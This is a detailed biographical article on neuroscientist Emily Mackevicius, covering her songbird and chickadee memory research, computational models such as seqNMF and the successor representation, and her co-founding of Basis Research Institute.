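# Emily Mackevicius: from songbird neuroscience to Basis Research Institute

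## Her career from mathematics to a nonprofit AI institute

Emily Mackevicius is a neuroscientist and a co-founder and director of Basis Research Institute (Basis), a nonprofit for applied AI research. She earned her doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for research on how songbirds learn to sing, then went to Columbia University to study birds that hide food and remember where they put it. At Basis she leads research on intelligence in groups, including fieldwork on the rats of New York City.

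Mackevicius came to AI through research on touch, birds, and the mathematics of learning and memory, the subjects of nearly all her publications apart from "NeuroAI for AI Safety". That 2024 roadmap, which she wrote with many others, covers what neuroscience could do to make AI systems safer, and it is most likely where readers who follow AI safety have seen her name. Basis also appears in the grant lists of a funder active in the field, but she is not an AI safety researcher in the usual sense.

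### Mathematics, touch and birdsong

Mackevicius studied for her bachelor's degree in mathematics at the University of Chicago from 2007 to 2011, according to her *Curriculum Vitae*. In summer 2009 she took part in the mathematics department's research programme for undergraduates, where she also taught a group of high-school students knot theory and applied probability. By 2010 she had turned to neuroscience and joined Sliman Bensmaia's laboratory at Chicago, which studied touch. She stayed there until she graduated. Her first paper, published in 2012, came from that work and examined how the millisecond timing of nerve impulses shapes what a touch feels like.

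She began her doctorate in 2011 in Michale Fee's laboratory at MIT and finished in 2018. She spent much of her time there teaching computational neuroscience, which describes brains with equations and simulations. She took a summer course in it at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in 2012 and returned as a teaching assistant from 2013 to 2017. Over the same years she founded and ran a tutorial series at MIT, with problem sets and videos, and in 2015 her department gave her an award for undergraduate teaching.

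Birdsong lends itself to that mathematical treatment. A young songbird hears an adult tutor, often its father, and forms a memory of the song. Then it babbles, much as a human infant does, and over time brings its own song closer to the one it remembers. (Chickens and geese do nothing of the kind; they don't learn their calls.)

Computer scientists study trial-and-error learning under the name of reinforcement learning. A learner tries out actions, receives a number, the reward, that scores how things went, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more of it. Nobody shows it the right answer. In a standard scheme the learner keeps a running estimate, V, of the total reward it can expect from its present situation, with later reward counting for less. After each step it works out how far off that estimate was:

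δ = r + γ · V(next situation) − V(present situation)

Here r is the reward the learner has just received, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight given to future rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9, and a learner expected 5 from its current situation, received no reward, and moved to a situation worth 8. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2. The result is better than expected, so the learner raises its original estimate a little and becomes more likely to repeat the action it took.

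In Heavybit's *Ep. #28, Collective Intelligence with Emily Mackevicius*, an interview for the podcast Generationship, she described a dopamine signal in the bird's brain that behaves much like δ. Dopamine spikes slightly when a song comes out better than the bird expected and dips slightly when it comes out worse. She dwelt on the reward itself. The bird judges its song against what the tutor taught it, rather than being fed for singing well, so it has learned what to count as a reward. She pointed out that people do the same when they invent a game and suddenly care a great deal about throwing an object into a box.

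### Columbia, and a gradual move out of academia

At Columbia, from 2018, she worked both in Dmitriy Aronov's laboratory and at the Center for Theoretical Neuroscience. Her research moved from how birds learn songs to how other birds remember where they hid seeds. The Simons Foundation's *Emily Mackevicius, Ph.D*, a profile from the start of her fellowship there, contrasts song, which takes long practice, with the memory of a hiding place, which a bird must form from a single episode. She had won two three-year postdoctoral fellowships, a Helen Hay Whitney Fellowship in 2019 and a place in the Simons Society of Fellows. She could not hold both, and took the Simons fellowship from 2020 to 2023.

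In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave her a Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00), which covers up to two years of postdoctoral training and then three years of research in a faculty or equivalent post. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Emily Mackevicius, PhD* describes her project on the hippocampus, a brain region that animals need for remembering places and events. She set out to find what hippocampal memory contributes when birds of several species forage together and each has to decide where to look.

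Mackevicius had been a director of Basis for about a year when she received the NIH award, though her record looked like that of someone about to become a professor.

By her own account, Mackevicius had been interested in AI for a while, mostly as something to talk about with friends, and had used some of its techniques in her research. As her interest grew, she started talking with her future co-founders about how their research connected with hers, and thought it would be "really cool to start something new there". Around the same time, she was considering applying for tenure-track jobs, the junior professorships that can lead to a permanent post. She realised that she loved some parts of academic life and wished that others, which she did not specify, "were a little bit different". She told Heavybit that founding an institute was a chance to define, with others, the sort of place she wanted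 to work in.

The Basis team's 2022 founding document is more specific. Fan Yang (2025), in *Basis*, republished it in Chinese with much of the English original alongside. The team complained that AI researchers in ordinary universities and companies often lack the time, resources or incentive to turn their results into software that other people can reuse. The team also argued that when such researchers take on an applied problem, they often do it to demonstrate a method or meet a business need, and the work rarely feeds back into basic research. Basis would offer most of its staff long-term contracts, with salaries that did not depend on any particular grant. The team hoped to spare them the funding risk, the pressure to publish and the administrative load. Because the document is a collective text, it is only indirect evidence of what Mackevicius herself disliked, but its complaints resemble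 common ones about the tenure track, and she probably shared some of them.

She left Columbia gradually. An older Basis team page lists her as a director of the institute, a Simons fellow and a Columbia postdoc. Her CV still listed the Columbia position as current in 2024, the year she added the post of senior research scientist at Basis. The institute now describes her time at Columbia in the past tense.

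### What Basis is for

Basis' *Our Mission* names Zenna Tavares, Eli Bingham and Mackevicius as the three co-founders, all of them directors. Tavares studies how people get from observation to knowledge, and held a position at Columbia's Zuckerman Institute while Mackevicius worked there. Bingham is a machine-learning researcher who co-created Pyro, a programming language for reasoning under uncertainty. Mackevicius is the experimental scientist of the three. By 2026 the team page listed about thirty people, including interns, visitors and part-time staff.

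The institute has two goals. The first is "to understand and build intelligence", by which Basis means working out the mathematics of reasoning, learning, deciding and explaining, and then writing software that uses it. The second is to improve society's ability to solve problems that now look intractable. The earlier version of the first goal, in the 2022 document, was more concrete. It was to build a "universal reasoning engine" that would let a group of any size apply all the world's knowledge to any decision. AI safety appears in neither version of the goals, although the founders wrote that people should be able to use the engine safely and that staff should keep asking what their work might do to individuals and to society.

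The most distinctive part of the plan is the way it combines the two goals. The team would identify a general principle of reasoning, write it into software, and use the unfinished software on a practical problem that existing tools cannot handle. They would then use what they learned to improve the software and repeat the process. Each problem has to matter in its own right and also require a general advance in the technology. Basis's projects have included modeling a city so that residents can explore the effects of rezoning, and reconstructing how living cells change over time when every measurement destroys the sample. Mackevicius's own work for the institute has also included co-producing *Djali*, an installation for the 2023 Venice Architecture Biennale that combined AI with Afrofuturist storytelling.

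Basis is small and has grown unevenly. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Basis Research Institute* show that it took in almost $3.0 million in its first gift-funded year and spent only about $53,000. In the year to June 2024 it took in $0.5 million and spent $1.5 million. The following year it took in $4.7 million and spent $2.9 million. Fan mentions project money from ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research.

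Some of the institute's income has come from a donor well known to AI safety organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which assesses grants on behalf of the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and others, lists $126,000 for Basis in its first round of 2023. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a further $296,000. This connection shows little about Basis, because both sums were for general support, and in 2024 the whole recommendation came from the assessors of a separate "Fairness Track", while the main track's assessors allotted Basis nothing. Even if Tallinn paid both grants in full before July 2025, they made up less than 5% of what the institute had taken in by then.

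### Probabilistic programming and ChiRho

In the year they founded Basis, Mackevicius also co-organised Beyond Bayes, a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning. She recruited speakers and moderated a panel. The workshop's name refers to Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a belief based on evidence. The rule also underlies probabilistic programming, the technique behind the founders' earlier software and much of the institute's current work.

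In probabilistic programming, a researcher writes a model with uncertain quantities as a program, and software then infers those quantities from data. Take a bird feeder. The program picks an hourly rate of visits at random from a wide range, and then generates a random number of visits for each hour at that rate. Run forwards, it makes up data. Now the researcher supplies real counts, say 4, 7 and 5 visits in three successive hours, and the software reasons backwards to the rates that could plausibly have produced them. In symbols,

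p(rate | counts) ∝ p(counts | rate) × p(rate)

so the probability of a rate, given the counts, is proportional to how well that rate predicts the counts multiplied by how likely it seemed beforehand. The result is a spread of possible rates, with most of the probability somewhere around 5 an hour. The practical attraction is that a researcher who wants a different model (one in which visits drop off after dark, for instance) changes a few lines and can often leave the inference to the same software.

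Programs of this kind can also express questions about cause and effect. Suppose the owner of the feeder fills it more often in cold weather, and cold weather makes birds hungrier. Days with a full feeder will then have more visits, partly because of the cold. To find the effect of the food by itself, the researcher replaces the line that decides how full the feeder is with "full", leaves the weather alone, and runs the program again. Unlike observing a full feeder, filling it yourself tells you nothing about the weather. "What if" questions about a particular day work similarly. The researcher infers that day's hidden conditions from what happened, keeps them fixed, changes one line and reruns the program.

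ChiRho is the institute's open-source software for questions like these. Basis' *Our work* describes it as an experimental language for causal reasoning, and Mackevicius told Heavybit that it also covers dynamical systems, which change over time according to rules. Basis regards such software as its main research output, ahead of papers.

### The group she leads

Mackevicius heads the Collaborative Intelligent Systems group. In the same interview, she said she studies collaboration because researchers have put a lot of effort into the kind of intelligence that makes one individual the best chess or Go player, while many of the things that impress her most are what people and animals do together. The group aims to build software tools that scientists, policymakers and the public can use to reason about collaboration across species and at very different scales. It publishes its code for analysing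 animal groups under the name collab-creatures.

The founders of Basis wrote in 2022 that they planned to organise the work around temporary projects rather than fixed research groups with permanent managers. "Collaborative intelligent systems" was one of those projects, but it has lasted long enough for the institute to call it a group, which Mackevicius leads. It has also drawn outside funding. The Wild Animal Initiative's *Environmental drivers of welfare in urban rats* records a $100,000 grant to her for work on wild rats. Basis's team page, written ahead of the autumn 2026 term, still lists her as the group's leader and as a director.

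## Recording neurons in singing and food-hiding birds

### From babble to song

At MIT, Mackevicius studied zebra finches, a species in which only the males sing. A young male begins by babbling sounds of random length and gradually learns to copy his tutor's song. At around 58 days old, he repeats one rough sound, called the protosyllable, which lasts roughly a tenth of a second. Distinct syllables appear within days, and by about 73 days he sings them in a fixed order.

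A brain region called HVC (the letters are its full name) sets the timing of the song. A bird can babble without it, but he needs it for every later stage. In an adult, the neurons that carry HVC's output each fire a short burst at their own moment in the song, in the same order every time, forming a neural sequence. Different syllables have largely separate sequences. A babbling bird has only brief fragments of a sequence, so the rest must develop as he learns.

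In *Growth and splitting of neural sequences in songbird vocal development*, Okubo, Mackevicius and colleagues (2015) recorded 1,149 HVC neurons in 35 birds, 32 of them juveniles. Only 3 of 39 neurons fired rhythmically in babbling birds, compared with 70 of 135 at the protosyllable stage. These rhythmic neurons fired at different delays after the sound began, and together covered the whole protosyllable and the gap after it.

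The team suspected that new syllables arise when this one sequence splits. If so, a bird that has just started to sing two syllables should have many neurons that fire during both, and fewer as he gets older. They checked this with 769 neurons in six juveniles. In the bird with the most recordings, 22 of 105 neurons fired during both new syllables, at about the same delay in each. Some weeks later, the count was 10 of 100. The share also fell across the three birds the team could follow into later stages. But electrodes of this kind lose an HVC neuron within hours, so the figures compare different neurons at different ages, and nobody watched a shared neuron become specific to one syllable.

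Tatsuo Okubo made the recordings. Mackevicius and Hannah Payne built the accompanying model, which they had begun on the Woods Hole summer course. Its simplified neurons start with random connections, and a few "seed" neurons receive an outside signal whenever a syllable begins. A connection gets stronger when one of its neurons tends to fire just before the other. Connections also compete, so some grow at the expense of others. When Mackevicius and Payne activated the seeds every 100 milliseconds, the network formed a single chain. They then activated the seeds in two alternating groups and increased both the competition and the inhibition. The chain split in two, with many shared neurons at first and fewer later, as in the birds. That makes splitting a plausible mechanism, though different rules in HVC might produce the same pattern.

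Okubo and colleagues compared the process to the evolution of new genes, in which a working gene is copied and the two copies then diverge. A bird that has learned to fit one sound between breaths could reuse that skill in both new syllables.

### Where the sequences come from

The model doesn't explain what drives the seed neurons. In a 2018 review, Mackevicius and her supervisor, Michale Fee, proposed that the memory of the tutor's song drives them, which would give HVC sequences of the right number and length. The review also linked song to reinforcement learning, where a learner must be able to recognize which situation it is in before it can learn what to do there. In song, each moment is such a situation. In *Building a state space for song learning*, a talk with the same title as the review, Fee (2021) described how the HVC sequence also reaches the brain's song-learning circuits,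 presumably so that they can make changes at the right moment.

Mackevicius, Happ and Fee (2020), in *An avian cortical circuit for chunking tutor song syllables into simple vocal-motor units*, looked for the seeding signal in NIf, a region that connects hearing areas to HVC. Many neurons there fired near the start of a syllable, both when young birds sang (89 recordings, 13 birds) and when they listened to a tutor (103 recordings, 14 birds). In a computer model, such signals could train HVC. But only 8 of the 24 neurons recorded in both conditions responded in both, so the link between hearing and singing is looser than one would infer from the averages.

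Adults probably don't need the signal. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* (2025) presents evidence that adult HVC can complete a song without patterned input from its best-known sources. That finding is compatible with the seeding idea, which is about juveniles.

If the tutor's song seeds the sequences, a bird that has never heard a tutor shouldn't have any. This is hard to test because researchers usually find HVC sequences by lining up many recordings on a syllable that the bird repeats almost exactly, and an untutored bird's song is too variable to provide a reliable one.

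### seqNMF: finding sequences without the song

*Unsupervised discovery of temporal sequences in high-dimensional datasets, with applications to neuroscience* (Mackevicius, Bahle and colleagues, 2019) presents seqNMF, an algorithm that avoids this problem by finding repeated sequences using only the neural data.

The recording is a table, X, with a row for each neuron and a column for each time step. The software tries to rebuild X from a few patterns. Each pattern, W, is a narrower table with the same rows but only L columns, and it records which neuron fires when within the sequence. Each pattern also has a timeline, H, which is close to zero except where the pattern begins. To rebuild the recording, the software places a copy of the pattern at every start time, scales it by the height of H at that point, and adds up all the copies. This operation is a convolution:

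X̃(n, t) = Σₖ Σ_ℓ W(n, k, ℓ) × H(k, t − ℓ)

Here X̃ is the rebuilt table, n the neuron, t the time step, k the pattern and ℓ the position within the pattern. No entry in W or H may be negative. The software starts with random values for W and H and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the squared difference between X̃ and X.

Researchers had already used this method on speech. The user has to decide in advance how many patterns to allow, but usually doesn't know how many there are. The team's simulated test had three sequences, each made up of ten neurons firing in turn over 30 time steps. Each sequence occurred about 60 times in a recording of 15,000 steps. When the team allowed 20 patterns, the method typically used all 20 unless a correction was added.

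It can do this without making the reconstruction any worse. It can overlay two weaker copies of a pattern, assign the first five neurons to one pattern and the last five to another, or use one pattern for 30 of the occurrences and an identical copy for the other 30. The result depends on the random starting values, so two runs on the same data may produce different "sequences".

The fix is an extra term in the cost function, the quantity that the software makes as small as possible. In outline:

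cost = Σ (X̃ − X)² + λ × Σ over pairs i ≠ j of (match between pattern i and the data) × (use of pattern j at about the same time)

The timelines of the identical twins, A and B, never overlap, so a penalty on overlapping timelines would miss them. But A matches the data at all 60 occurrences, including the 30 where the software uses B, so every use of B increases the actual penalty, and vice versa. The best solution is therefore to keep one twin for all 60 and shrink the other to nothing. This is how patterns "compete". "At about the same time" means within one pattern length, so the penalty also catches a sequence that the software has cut into halves. With the penalty in place, Mackevicius and colleagues recovered the three true sequences, and different random starts gave almost identical answers.

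The user still has to choose λ, the strength of the penalty. Duplicates return if it is too low, and all patterns but one disappear if it is too high. The team advises finding the value at which the two terms of the cost function balance, then going somewhat higher; two to five times that value worked well in most of their simulations. Even when each neuron took part in only half of a pattern's occurrences, the recovered patterns were typically more than 80% similar to the true ones. Large random shifts in the timing of individual neurons impaired the method more than missing activity did.

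Recordings of two rats in a maze were a better test of seqNMF than simulations, whose designers know what a sequence looks like. Other researchers had already found sequences in these recordings by averaging over many runs. Without any information about what the rats were doing, seqNMF found one sequence in the first rat. In the second, it usually found separate sequences for left trials, right trials and the run up the stem of the maze. These results agreed with the earlier analysis.

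### Birds raised without a tutor

The method made the test on untutored birds possible. In *Self-organization of songbird neural sequences during social isolation* (2023), Mackevicius, Gu and colleagues had female finches, which do not sing, foster eight males from the age of 15 days or earlier. They compared these birds with a ninth male, whose father tutored him. The team used a virus to make the birds' neurons produce a protein that glows when a cell is active, and filmed HVC through a miniature microscope on each bird's head.

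The untutored birds also had sequences, but these accounted for 27% of the activity on average, compared with 46% in the tutored bird, and their link to the sound of the song was 58% as strong. The sequences broke off at varying points in all eight birds. In seven of the birds, groups of neurons sometimes stayed active for half a second or more, whereas a normal bird's neurons would fire brief bursts one after another.

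The team then introduced a tutor late in the birds' development. A zebra finch can memorise a song after hearing about 75 seconds of it in a single day, but this ability fades from around 65 days of age. Four of the eight birds learned. Those four had begun with fewer sequences (two on average, against 3.25), and their sequences were less strongly linked to the song they were already singing. Mackevicius and colleagues concluded that firmly established sequences may interfere with learning. This is plausible, but with four birds in each group, the effect of the sequences is hard to separate from that of age. The learners first met their tutor at 60.5 days on average and the others at 78.75. The difference was not statistically significant, but that means little in a sample this small. The best evidence against age as the whole explanation comes from two brothers. One had clear sequences at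 61 days and failed to learn, while the other had much less mature ones at 64 days and succeeded.

The microscope also let the team follow the same neurons from day to day, which Okubo's electrodes could not do. The four learners each sang a new syllable within a day or two of tutoring. The team traced the neurons behind that syllable back in time and found a recognisable version of their sequence from before the bird met his tutor, though it was then only loosely connected to any sound. The correlations between the earlier and later versions were modest, from 0.20 to 0.45, but in all four birds they were higher than chance alignment in time would produce. A stricter comparison, which shuffled the neurons' identities, gave a clear result in only two birds.

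Sequences can therefore form without a tutor, so the authors revised their earlier hypothesis. They suggested that the brain first builds a set of timed moments largely on its own and later attaches sounds to them. This idea suits reinforcement learning because the learner's situations stay fixed while its actions change. Newer work supports the role of reward in this account. Kasdin, Duffy and their colleagues (2025) found that dopamine in young finches rose after a bird sang a syllable closer to his eventual adult song than his recent attempts had been, and fell after he sang a worse one.

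### Barcodes in the chickadee hippocampus

At Columbia, Mackevicius began studying black-capped chickadees, which hide seeds one at a time in scattered places and need the hippocampus to find them again. These birds appeal to neuroscientists because they form a separate memory for each hidden seed, at a known place and time.

For *Barcoding of episodic memories in the hippocampus of a food-caching bird* (2024), Chettih, Mackevicius and colleagues built an arena 76 cm square with 128 hiding places, each under a rubber flap. In a typical session, a bird hid roughly 70 to 150 seeds. The team recorded 4,366 hippocampal neurons in five birds and found that 56% of the neurons were place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Place cell activity changes smoothly with location, so it is nearly the same at sites 5 cm apart and less similar at sites farther apart.

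When a bird hid a seed, most excitatory neurons went quiet. A typical neuron fired below its average rate on 93% of these occasions, but on the rest it produced some of its strongest recorded bursts. Each hidden seed had its own scattered set of active neurons, which the team named a barcode. The same neurons took part in both codes, so there is no separate group of barcode cells.

On a scale where two visits to the same site have a similarity of 1, neural activity during two acts of hiding a seed at the same site had a similarity of about 4.5, higher than place cells alone would produce. At neighbouring sites, the similarity dropped to the level expected from place cells. To isolate the barcode, the researchers estimated the place activity at each site from the sites around it and subtracted that, along with the average response to hiding a seed. The remaining activity reappeared when the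 bird retrieved the seed (similarity 3.0), less strongly when it lifted the flap only to check (1.6), and weakly when it landed without opening the flap (0.55).

If a chickadee hides a seed under one flap, eats it, and later hides another in the same spot, the place code is much the same both times and can't distinguish the two events. The barcodes partly can. Two successive barcodes at one site were similar, but they became less alike with each further seed the bird hid there, and the passage of time alone did not explain the change. Of all the retrievals at a site, the first one after the bird hid a seed matched that seed's barcode best, even 45 minutes later.

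Chettih and colleagues proposed that the brain uses a barcode as a label and attaches the place and the food to it. If place cells connected directly to neurons that respond to a seed, memories of nearby sites would interfere with each other, because their place codes overlap. Labels with little in common would avoid this. Programmers use hash codes similarly, to turn similar inputs into very different identifiers. The evidence is stronger for neighbouring sites, where the barcodes are unrelated, than for repeated events at a single site, where they are only partly different.

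Mackevicius is joint first author with Selmaan Chettih, who made the recordings that revealed the barcodes. To look for changes in the place code, Mackevicius used a head-mounted microscope to film neurons in seven more birds on a circular track, where they passed the same sites many times before and after hiding a seed. Place cells clustered around the feeder that gave food, as they do around rewards in rodents, but not around hidden seeds. Hiding a seed caused no detectable change in where or how strongly the cells fired. The experiment could have missed subtler changes, but it makes it less likely that the place code stores the memories and that barcodes are a by-product. Dmitriy Aronov, who led the laboratory, supervised the project, and Stephanie Hale helped with the birds and the analysis.

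Mackevicius also contributed to a study of how information reaches the hippocampus. In mammals most of it comes through the entorhinal cortex, which birds don't obviously have. In *An entorhinal-like region in food-caching birds*, Applegate, Gutnichenko and colleagues (2023) injected tracers into chickadee brains and found that the largest input comes from a strip of tissue right beside the hippocampus, with connections laid out much as in a rat. They then recorded 1,270 cells there in four tufted titmice, relatives of the chickadee. Of the 405 whose activity depended on location, 258 fired in several spots and 83 fired along the walls. Both patterns resemble entorhinal activity in mammals. None of the cells passed the standard test for grid cells, the mammalian neurons whose firing spots form a regular lattice, so the paper's term "grid-like" is generous.

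### Whether birds use barcodes to remember

A barcode begins to return about a quarter of a second before the bird's beak touches the flap, when the bird is already at the site. A chickadee would need the barcode earlier to use it in deciding where to fly, and Chettih and colleagues acknowledged that they had not shown it returning that early. Their analysis also covered only about an hour, while chickadees can remember a hidden seed for up to a month.

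In a published reply, *What is the nature of cache memory in Parids?*, Smulders and Cheng (2025) argued that the findings fit cued recall (the sight of a hiding place brings back the memory) better than free recall (the bird remembers it from elsewhere). They thought cued recall would suit chickadees and their relatives, which hide food where they regularly forage and so will come across the hiding places again.

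They also explained how the experiment could have missed free recall. Every site in the arena is potentially visible from every other, whereas marsh tits in the wild leave at least two metres between hidden items. The team also averaged neural activity around the moment of arrival, which would hide a barcode that appeared eight seconds before one retrieval and three seconds before the next. Smulders and Cheng suggested searching for barcodes in the 20 seconds or so before each retrieval separately, ideally when the bird isn't looking at the site.

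The Transmitter's *Gazing at a location from afar activates place cells in chickadees* describes later work by Aronov and Hannah Payne, Mackevicius's partner on the HVC model. They found that place cells respond when a chickadee looks at a location from afar, and that activity rises just before it looks at a site where it has recently found food. The hippocampus therefore represents distant places, partly from memory. This makes barcodes at a distance more plausible, but the evidence is about place cells, not barcodes.

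Other follow-up work asks how a brain could produce barcodes at all. Fang, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus enables efficient memory binding*, a group that includes Chettih and Aronov but not Mackevicius, simulated a network whose neurons receive information about place and also connect to one another at random:

dv/dt = −g(x) · v + r · J · x + p

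Here v is the neurons' voltage, x their firing rates, p the place input, J the random connections, g a leak that keeps activity from growing without limit, and r a switch that turns the connections on (1) or off (0). With the connections off, the network passes on the place code; turning them on makes activity circulate and scrambles the input, so that neighbouring sites produce much less similar patterns. Fang and colleagues then let neurons that fired together strengthen their connections. The network could later recover a stored pattern from the place input alone, and it confused similar memories less often than it did without barcodes. The simulation shows that one population of neurons can carry both codes, as the recordings suggest, and that barcodes would be useful if the brain used them this way.

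Recordings alone can't show whether barcodes cause recall. Even a barcode that appeared before the bird set off might only accompany recall while some other process caused it. To find out, researchers would have to block or trigger a barcode and watch where the bird goes. In *Chickadees are Memory Geniuses*, a 2024 release from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, Chettih described one version, in which researchers would activate a barcode artificially and see whether the bird heads for the seed linked to it.

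## Models of prediction and foraging, and fieldwork on city rats

At Columbia, Mackevicius worked on a theory of how the hippocampus might predict where an animal's moves are likely to lead. Such predictions would help a chickadee that remembers where it hid a seed decide where to fly. At Basis, she turned to animals that forage in groups and filmed them in the field, first birds and then rats.

### A table of expected visits

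In reinforcement learning, the value estimate V combines what an animal knows about where it tends to go and where the rewards are. If the food moves, the animal has to correct V by trial and error, even though it still knows its way around. The successor representation separates the two kinds of knowledge. It is a table of how often the animal, starting from each place, can expect to visit every other place, with later visits counting for less.

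Let T be the table of single steps, so that the entry in row s and column s′ is the probability of moving from place s to place s′. Multiplying T by itself gives the probabilities for two steps, and so on. The successor representation, M, adds up all these tables and discounts each further step by γ:

M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, which counts the visit the animal is making now.

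Suppose a bird always flies round three trees in the order A, B, C and back to A, and γ is 0.5. Starting at A, it is at A now (which counts as 1), again after three flights (1/8), again after six (1/64), and so on, which totals 8/7. Its visits to B add up to 4/7 and those to C to 2/7. A tree's value is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the reward at that place. If C has a reward of 7 and the other trees have none, A is worth 2, B is worth 4 and C is worth 8. If the food then moves to B, the same table gives values of 4, 8 and 2 without the bird having to fly another lap.

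Other researchers had already proposed that the hippocampus holds a table like this. On their account, a place cell for C fires most at C, but also somewhat at B and a little at A, because those places lead to C. Its firing area should therefore stretch backwards along a route the animal always travels in one direction, and real place cells do develop this skew.

### How neurons could compute it

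The standard algorithm for learning M adjusts the table directly after every move. In a brain, that would require each connection to change according to the activity of many neurons that it doesn't link. *Neural learning rules for generating flexible predictions and computing the successor representation* (Fang, Aronov and colleagues, 2023) proposed a network that stores only T and calculates M from it whenever M is needed. Ching Fang, who later led the work on the barcode network, is the first author. Mackevicius is the last author, who is usually the senior scientist on a neuroscience project.

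The network has one neuron for each place. The connection from one neuron to another is as strong as the probability of moving between their places, and an outside input, φ, excites the neuron for the animal's present location. The activity of the neurons, x, then changes as follows:

Δx = −x + γ · J · x + φ

J, the matrix of connection strengths, is T with its rows and columns swapped. The discount γ serves as the network's gain, which scales the activity passing between neurons. When the activity stops changing, x equals (I − γJ)⁻¹φ, which is the row of M for the present place. In the example, neuron A starts at 1 and passes 1/2 to B, B passes 1/4 to C, and C returns 1/8 to A. The totals settle at 8/7 for A, 4/7 for B and 2/7 for C.

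With the same connections, raising the gain to 0.9 gives A the entries 3.7, 3.3 and 3.0, a prediction that reaches much further ahead. An animal could therefore change how far ahead it looks without learning anything new. If one path changes, the network has to relearn only that step, whereas much of a stored M would be out of date.

To learn T, the connection from neuron j to neuron i changes after every step:

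ΔJ(i, j) = η × xⱼ(before) × [xᵢ(now) − Σₖ J(i, k) × xₖ(before)]

Here η is the learning rate, and the expression in brackets is the difference between neuron i's actual activity and the activity predicted from one step earlier. Connections to i from neurons that have just fired get stronger if i is more active than predicted and weaker if it is less active. The difference is much like the error δ, except that it measures the error in predicting the next place rather than the reward. Everything in the formula is available at neuron i, which makes the rule more biologically plausible.

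The network learns slowly with a fixed learning rate η, so Fang and colleagues let a neuron's outgoing connections change quickly at first and more slowly as the neuron accumulated activity. On a simulated circular track, one neuron developed a sizeable firing area after a single lap, and the area gradually skewed over later laps. Real place cells show both effects.

The design's weakness is that activity can build up as it circulates. The simplest version became unstable and learned the wrong table when the gain during learning was above 0.6. Limiting each neuron's activity raised that threshold to about 0.8. The other solution was to learn at low gain and raise it only for recall. The team suggested that acetylcholine might switch the gain in the brain, because it weakens recurrent connections and speeds up learning.

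The model also worked best when its connections responded to activity a few hundred milliseconds apart, a longer interval than the usual rule for learning from the timing of nerve impulses would suggest. Experimenters could look for this longer interval. But one step in the simulations lasted a third of a second, so the best interval probably depends on how quickly the simulated animal moves from place to place.

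The team compared the model with real neurons using Hannah Payne's recordings of titmice foraging at random in an arena. They gave the network the birds' actual paths and more realistic inputs, in which neighbouring places excited overlapping sets of neurons. They then compared the network's place cells with the birds' on the size of the firing areas and the number per cell. The network's cells were most like the birds' when few inputs were active at once and the inputs stayed similar over about 9 cm. A feedforward network, which uses the standard algorithm and has no circulating activity, predicted the birds' movements about as well, but its place cells were much less like the birds' cells.

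That is some evidence for recurrent connections, at least against this one rival, but much weaker evidence for prediction. Changing the gain, which also changed how far ahead the network looked, hardly affected the match, and looking further ahead made the sizes fit slightly worse. Many networks could reproduce two summary statistics after a search over possible inputs, so the comparison doesn't establish that titmice compute M. In *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* (2025), Kahn, Bassett and Daw wrote that it was still unknown how people and animals acquire the representation. *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* (2025) uses the same equations for the learning rule in a larger model that also learns which actions to choose.

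### From one bird to a flock

In September 2024, Rafal Urbaniak, Marjorie Xie and Mackevicius published the first paper from the Basis programme on animal groups. The paper, in *Scientific Reports*, describes how to infer what a bird in a flock cares about by watching where it goes. Such a bird has the other birds to consider as well as the food. They may know where to feed or spot a hawk first, but they also compete with it for food.

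Fetty (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Animal Group Behavior*, describes how the team divided the work. Xie, a neuroscientist and former Basis intern, worked with Mackevicius on a model of a bird's choices. Urbaniak, a logician by training, built the statistical models. Mackevicius advised the project, collected the bird data and helped with the analysis.

In Xie's model, a bird looks at the places within a certain radius and moves according to what it values there. It may value food, being near other birds, or information from them. In simplified form:

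value of a place = a × food + b × nearness to other birds + c × information from other birds

To a cognitive scientist, a is how much the bird values food. To a neuroscientist, the same term describes the brain's predictive map of food locations, similar to M. To a statistician, a is a weight that measures how well food predicts the next move. The team derived mathematical equivalences between these descriptions, as Mackevicius explained in *Linking cognitive strategy, neural mechanism, and movement statistics in group foraging behaviors*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. An estimate of the statistical weight is therefore also an estimate of the bird's preference.

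The researchers infer the weights from the birds' movements, just as one infers the hourly rate from the counts in the bird-feeder example. If a sparrow keeps passing up good food to land beside other sparrows, b must be large relative to a. The researchers tested the method on simulated foragers and then on existing locust data, where they replicated an earlier finding that locusts use other locusts' behavior to decide where to feed. Finally, they applied it to video of small birds in Central Park, including sparrows and chickadees, and compared how close each species preferred to stay to other birds.

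The method's inferences depend on what the observers measure. If two sparrows land beside the same crumbs and the observers miss the crumbs, the birds will look as if they like each other's company. Movement alone also can't show which of the three descriptions is literally true of the bird. Because of the equivalences between the descriptions, a bird that follows a simple rule of thumb could move just like one with a predictive map in its hippocampus, and nobody could tell them apart from the video.

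### Filming rats in the dark

The rat project began when Ralph Peterson, who had studied gerbil calls for his doctorate, contacted Mackevicius while she was filming birds in Central Park with a thermal camera. He asked whether she was recording sound and whether she had seen any rodents. They went out at night with her camera and his ultrasonic microphone, without a precise hypothesis, he told Khaled in *Episode 1* of the podcast Frivolous Science. Peterson later became a postdoctoral fellow at Basis.

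Peterson, Batenkov and colleagues reported the results in *Computational Urban Ecology of New York City Rats*, a preprint from July 2025. The other two authors are Ahmed El Hady, of the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior in Germany, and Mackevicius, who held the permit for research in the city's parks. In July 2024, the team recorded rats at three places in Manhattan, which The Transmitter's *Hitting city streets to record rat behaviors* identifies as the Union Square subway station, a wooded part of Central Park and a street corner in Harlem. The team used public data to help choose the sites, since New Yorkers report about 50 rat sightings a day to the city's complaints line.

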